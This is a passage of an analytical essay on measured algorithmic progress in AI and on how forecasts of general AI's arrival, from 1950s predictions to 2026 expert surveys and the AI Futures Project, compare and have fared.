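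It also means that small laboratories have seen much slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a very small training run, better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain. Better chips gave about a 32-fold gain over a decade.

The mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only part of the network, may be another change of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² operations and twentyfold at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grew with scale. With a sevenfold gain, the total gain rises to nearly 11,800 and the transformer's share falls to 63%, while mixture of experts supplies 21%. The credit would then go to three innovations instead of two, leaving even less for small improvements.

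Scale also matters for estimating whether AI research can accelerate itself, because those estimates depend on how fast algorithms improve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company's 2026 methods need 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match what its 2025 methods would achieve with 10²⁶, a gain of 3.3. The same new methods give a gain of only 2.5 when tested at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵. Davidson thinks growth in computing inflates companies' figures only slightly, because they measure progress every few months. That is plausible when comparing consecutive models, but the 22,000-fold estimate spans eleven years and a huge increase in computing.

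### Better data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel and Han in September 2026, measured the gains from better model designs and better training text separately. Patel and Han took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

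The 2019 recipe was already a transformer, so these results don't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Both found that design changes since then have saved fairly little computing. The gains overlap here too. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years.

The data gains came mostly from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. In 2019 GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 developers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Many people make this kind of progress in small steps, and Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that AI systems could take over much of it, because a researcher can train a model on each candidate dataset and see which does best. However, small models may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do, and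 most of these datasets are selections from the same scrape of the web, so filtering can't keep improving them forever.

Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on design. Much of it let companies use far more computing without the training run breaking down, and that benefit doesn't appear as a saving. They compare it to building a container ship, which isn't faster than a sailboat but carries much more.

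Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, puts it at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests it might be 60-fold, based on the model that had reached each level of capability with the least computing so far. A reader objected in a comment that two or three models drive the 60-fold result, because their makers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which made the next models look like a huge advance.

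| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy benchmarks | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, known innovations only | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, all methods | 2.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined scores on many benchmarks | about 6 |
| MIRI | The cheapest model at each level | 16–60 |

Over ten years, the lowest of these rates compounds to a gain of about 90-fold, while a rate of sixfold per year compounds to 60-million-fold. Anyone who uses a trend in algorithmic progress to predict when autonomous AI will arrive has to choose among these rates, and the choice matters more than most of the other assumptions.

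### Kaplan's statement

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen figures that outsiders haven't. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there notes that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

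Some of Kaplan's data show models becoming more capable without getting better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The studies of text prediction above would not capture any of these gains.

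The statement also fits the outside estimates. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, algorithms account for 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. At the older rate of 2.7-fold a year, they would account for 41%.

But Kaplan was comparing algorithms with the computing used to train a model. Companies also use a great deal of computing to find the algorithms, so an efficient model can be the product of a very large research budget. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster will buy more computing for their experiments. Allowing for that lowers AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's guess of 80% to less than half.

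The two main innovations in the reconstruction took different amounts of computing to discover. The Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data made almost no difference at the sizes Kaplan's team tested in 2020, and finding it took a series of large, expensive training runs. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient in the smallest comparison, on models that a single modern graphics card could train within minutes. Forethought adds that more computing makes a good idea easier to recognise, because even a badly built transformer would easily beat the older networks at today's scale. A doctoral student could find the missing idea for growth if it resembles the transformer, but if it resembles the Chinchilla correction, it will probably look useless in a university laboratory, and only a company or a very well-funded public centre will notice it.

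### Abilities the old method never reaches

A compute-equivalent gain is finite only if the old method can reach the same performance with enough computing. A model whose weights stop changing at release won't get better at spotting odd invoices during a year at a bakery, however large it is. A method that made such improvement possible would have an infinite gain on a test of learning at work. On the usual tests of text prediction, it might have no gain or even look wasteful, because the system would use computing to stay able to learn.

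Byrnes lists several advances that don't fit the measure for similar reasons, including training on human feedback, models that handle pictures as well as text, and tools such as web search. Long reasoning is a partial exception. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though reasoning models cost more to run.

So a 22,000-fold gain in text prediction is very weak evidence of how close researchers are to growth. Nor do two large innovations in eleven years imply that the next one is about five years away, because both improved a task that networks could already do and that researchers could score automatically. Efficiency brings new abilities when computing is the obstacle, as it was for backpropagation after 1986. For growth, the companies already have the chips, and halving the cost of training would not show them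 how to build a system that learns from its work.

### Large lumps or many small pieces

These measurements bear on a 2008 argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, held on Hanson's blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as industry did, with many people improving many technologies and each improvement helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights could take a single system from unimpressive to far beyond people very quickly.

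Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence. This DeepMind program taught itself Go without using any human knowledge of how to play, and soon played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one striking case doesn't show that AI progress as a whole is unusually lumpy, and proposed a test using citations. If a few AI ideas were much more important than the rest, the leading AI papers should get a larger share of their field's citations than leading papers do in other fields. He saw no sign of that. In the comments, he defended the use of published work by noting that people who call the field lumpy also cite published results.

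Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea contributes, though the test is sensible in comparing AI with other fields. The papers that introduced the transformer and Adam, a popular optimiser (a method for adjusting a network's weights during training), are both among the most cited in machine learning. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the choice of optimiser was worth less than a factor of two, while the transformer was worth a factor of hundreds. Citations are also very unequal in every field, so AI's could be as unequal as chemistry's even if AI owed most of its progress to a handful of ideas.

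The efficiency studies support Yudkowsky on the number of ideas that matter, because a single change supplied 59% to 72% of eleven years' progress. But the improvement in training text was closer to what Hanson described, and so was the way the transformer's benefits arrived. Its advantage over the older networks grew as computers became more powerful, from about 77-fold in 2017 to about 1,300-fold in 2023 (352 × 3.7, with the balance corrected), so progress was fairly steady. Google published the design, so its competitors could use it too, and no developer pulled far ahead.

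Reasoning models may be a more recent example of one innovation producing much of the measured progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models began improving faster then, and that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models similarly doubled in late 2025. The two companies may have adopted the same innovation at different times. If so, part of the acceleration that METR's team credited to AI assistance came from an innovation that Anthropic adopted late.

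A sudden jump can also come from many small improvements. On 22 November, OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an explanation other than a breakthrough, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research in one model while also using much more computing. OpenAI's data can't rule this out, because they show when improvements reached a finished model, not when someone thought of them.

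According to AI Impacts' summary of his views, Hanson also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and that progress was unlikely to come in steps large enough for it to arrive without much warning. Progress in small steps doesn't imply a wait of a century, because researchers can take many small steps at once, and a single large step may take decades.

His point about warning depends on how quickly a new idea is used at full scale. The transformer's advantage took years to build up. If Scott Alexander is right that companies could now try a new design at full size almost at once, most of the gain from an equally important idea would come in the first large training run.

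## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive, and how they have fared

Anyone who gives a date for general AI is also guessing when researchers will find the missing ideas. People have made such guesses since the 1950s, and enough of the dates have passed to show large errors in both directions.

### The first forecasts

Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific discovery in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten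 years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years earlier.

In research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts and found that people often exaggerate how bold the early forecasts were. Simon, for example, added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and some jobs that involve meeting the public. This caveat makes his forecast only partly less bold, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that do every job better.

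In 1970 Life magazine published another famous forecast, quoting Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and he may have been misquoted, since the article was unreliable in other ways. It claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, although Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

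Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, and that designing it might take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he said that within ten or twenty years he expected remarkable advances from programs that search by rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from imitating the brain's neurons unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He was right about the neurons, since neural networks did not have their decisive success until 2012.

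Most early papers on AI gave no dates, so the optimists may simply have been keener to publish theirs. The best evidence of what was typical is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Expected wait in 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
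| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

About a quarter shared Simon's optimism, and nearly three in five expected success by 2022. The typical researcher's forecast was closer than those of the famous researchers, but it was still too early.

The field then grew wary of giving dates. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collection, because about 70% of it came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The five forecasts from before 1971 show that leading experts can be wrong by decades, but they are too few to estimate how much to add to a date given today.

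### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the results of the past 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

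| Question | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
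| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest error was about mathematics. Researchers expected to wait nearly thirty years for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than two years, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed two months later. Experts who made their forecasts in 2025 were closer, but not by much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of only about 6% a year.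 Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. First, he often assumed that AI would improve at a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Second, he misread how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly. Shannon made a similar point in 1963, warning that people extrapolate in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially.

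Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The large errors were all underestimates, and FRI had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

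These errors are not independent, however, because a single unexpected acceleration would raise mathematics scores, task lengths and revenue together. Ten forecasts that were too slow may therefore reflect only one surprise. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The forecasting record is better evidence about tests that computers can score than about general AI. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach a level they reached in about one. If forecasts of general AI overestimated the wait by the same factor, a predicted wait of 24 years would shrink to about five. But nobody has shown that the factor applies to growth.

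### The same question, four times

The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers since 2016 when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | People surveyed | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. A fourth survey followed in late 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The estimate of 2054 for mathematics comes from that survey, so researchers' forecasts for mathematics were still far too late even when they expected AI sooner.

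The definition is stricter than the one for general AI because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work. A machine that could do every office job but could not repair a roof would not qualify.

Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully automate all occupations only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the gap to the need for businesses to adopt the machines, but both questions asked what would be possible, not what businesses would do. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task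 than a world without surgeons or plumbers. A 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions means that neither date deserves much confidence.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel called LEAP, which includes AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. FRI asked the panel about general AI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

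Under LEAP's definition, the system must be commercially available, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a system before 2100. If it comes by then, the expected date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

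The panel's 50% date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century, though people often quote it without that condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives by 2100 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The other 20% covers general AI that comes after 2100 or never. Booch's few generations, which end in 2098 at the earliest, fall almost entirely within that 20%, so the typical expert on the panel thinks Booch is probably too pessimistic.

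LEAP's question was also about whether more than half the panel would agree that general AI exists, which is not quite the same as whether it will exist. Someone who expects general AI in 2045 and another five years of argument about it should answer 2050. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* recount that the institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed answers to a question of this kind.

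Panel members disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel also answered a question about which factors would enable or block general AI by 2040. The answers could help show how many ideas its members think are missing, but the institute's summary does not include them.

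One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looks slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while superforecasters said 2028. While the survey was still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes at the same success rate. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the task length would reach eight hours in about five months, or by the autumn of 2026.

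The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) expect an automated AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without the AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

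Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, though it is weak evidence about how soon AI will learn on the job.

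The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. On 27 November, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecast, 2026 | What has to arrive | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Survey | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
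| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | The same | Survey | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Several models, plus judgement | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Several models, plus judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | Judgement | By 2030 |
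| Erdil, November | Full automation | Judgement | Median 2040 |

Prediction markets fall in between. In early 2026, their central estimates were in the 2030s, as were those of models based on trends in computing power, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### How one group arrived at 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Newspapers later reported that its authors had moved their forecast later. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the single year in which they thought general AI was most likely to arrive, not the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. The two can differ by years, because general AI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late.

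Two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have published their medians for general AI over several years:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
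| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved earlier until the start of 2025, later during that year, and earlier again in 2026. Lifland began making large changes to his forecast when he found that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In 2025 he moved his date later, partly because the group corrected errors in its model.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for moving their forecasts earlier again. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also assumed that AI could take over a company's programming once it could do three-year tasks 80% of the time. He lowered the task length to one year, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months,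 this change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

In August the group added a simpler method. It estimates how much AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's figures: programmers worked twice as fast with AI, the remainder doubled every five months, and AI could take over all the programming at a speed-up of 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

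log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group also derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. The method is easy to check, but it depends heavily on how well people judge their own speed, and they have misjudged it badly before.

The August forecasts were also much less certain than a single year suggests. Lifland's median for fully automated programming was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. That would be a wait of more than 44 years, longer than an intellectual generation, for AI that takes over only the programming.

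METR's assessment of Anthropic then persuaded the group to bring its dates forward sharply. From it, the group calculated that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group then estimated the arrival of an automated AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
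|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

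The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on recent evidence about AI's progress, much of it from one company. The last method is especially doubtful because it keeps only the runs that predicted an event to which the model gave a very low probability. When such an event happens, the model may be wrong, and selecting those runs doesn't fix it. The group acknowledges that its model was wrong and lists possible reasons, but has not settled on one.

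The forecasters' estimates are also not fully independent, because Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time in August partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. But they have published their numbers, errors and changes of mind, which makes their forecasts easier to check than most. In August they judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of its time.

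### A yearly chance of success

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* takes a different approach. It treats general AI as an ambitious research goal that has some chance of success each year, and asks what that chance should be given how long people have tried. If the chance is p each year and stays the same, the probability of success within t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

If the chance of success is 2% each year, the chance of failing 25 years in a row is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of success within 25 years.

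| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 4% | 34% | 64% | 87% |

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the yearly chance of success falls from 1 in m in the first year to 1 in m + n after n failed years. If the chance was 1 in 300 when the field began in 1956, it would be about 1 in 370 now. After 70 years of failure, an estimate based only on the passage of time can't be higher than 1 in 71, or 1.4%, however hopeful the first researchers were. An estimate of 2% today would therefore need other evidence.

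Someone who believes in 2% or more therefore needs another reason, such as the growth in research effort. Davidson also considered counting attempts by the amount of research instead of by years. Suppose the next ten years bring as much research as the past 70. Starting from 1 in 300, the chance of success in those ten years is about 16%, compared with less than 3% if each year counts equally.

The other reason is that the method ignores visible progress. It would give the same answer whether the field's systems had just proved the Riemann hypothesis or had produced nothing since 1956. The method is therefore a useful starting point, and a check on people impressed by the latest results, but it gives a poor final estimate for 2026.

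It also puts the forecasts on a common scale. LEAP's experts gave about a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2% a year, and their figures for 2039 and 2065 imply nearly the same rate. Erdil's median of 2040 implies about 5% a year. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% before 2028 implies between 30% and 60% a year.

A constant 2% yearly chance of success is easy to reconcile with the past, since it would have left a 24% chance of no success in 70 years. A constant 5% would have left less than 3%. Erdil's forecast is therefore hard to accept without believing that the yearly chance has risen, and accepting the AI Futures Project's forecast requires believing that it has risen enormously.

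### Why one group says 2027 and another 2050

Different definitions explain only a few years of the 23-year gap. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for AI that can replace AI researchers, which is less than general AI. But the group also gives roughly even odds of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so it expects the larger achievement within about a year of the smaller one. That is a higher standard of skill than LEAP's 90th percentile. LEAP also requires a commercial release, a reasonable price and agreement among its members. Meeting those conditions could take several years, but is very unlikely to take twenty.

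The two groups also make different assumptions about delays. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if companies go as fast as they technically can. LEAP's members had to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate pauses. They may have expected these to add years, though LEAP's summary doesn't include an estimate.

The timing of the surveys and forecasts matters somewhat more. LEAP's survey closed six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In April, Kokotajlo's median for general AI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's about mid-2033, about 21 and 17 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts. LEAP's members may have changed their forecasts since, but they tend to do so slowly. The experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale between the summer of 2025 and the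 spring of 2026. But the AI Impacts surveys show that researchers can bring their date forward by 13 years in a single year. A similar change would take LEAP's experts from 2050 to 2037.

Most of the gap comes from different beliefs about how much research will speed up. Suppose LEAP's date means that 24 years of work remain at the past rate. At a constant speed-up of two, the work would finish in 2038. If the speed-up starts at two and doubles every year, as in the earlier calculation for a generation of research, the work would finish in a little over three years, early in 2030. Changing that one assumption removes about 20 of the 23 years. This is a rough guide, because LEAP's members probably already expected some speed-up, in which case they think more than 24 years of work remain.

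Forecasters disagreed about the speed-up well before METR's report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%. In scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. Six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

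Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more, because they can see unreleased models and internal results, but they also have money and careers at stake in rapid progress. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and 25 people are too few to measure the difference.

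The end of 2027 will be an early test of both forecasts, though the arrival of general AI by then would be much stronger evidence than its absence. LEAP's yearly chance of 2% implies a probability of about 2.4% by that date, while the AI Futures Project's figure is about 50%, the middle of its range. Someone who now considers both equally credible should favour LEAP by about two to one if general AI has not arrived by then, and the AI Futures Project by about twenty to one if it has.
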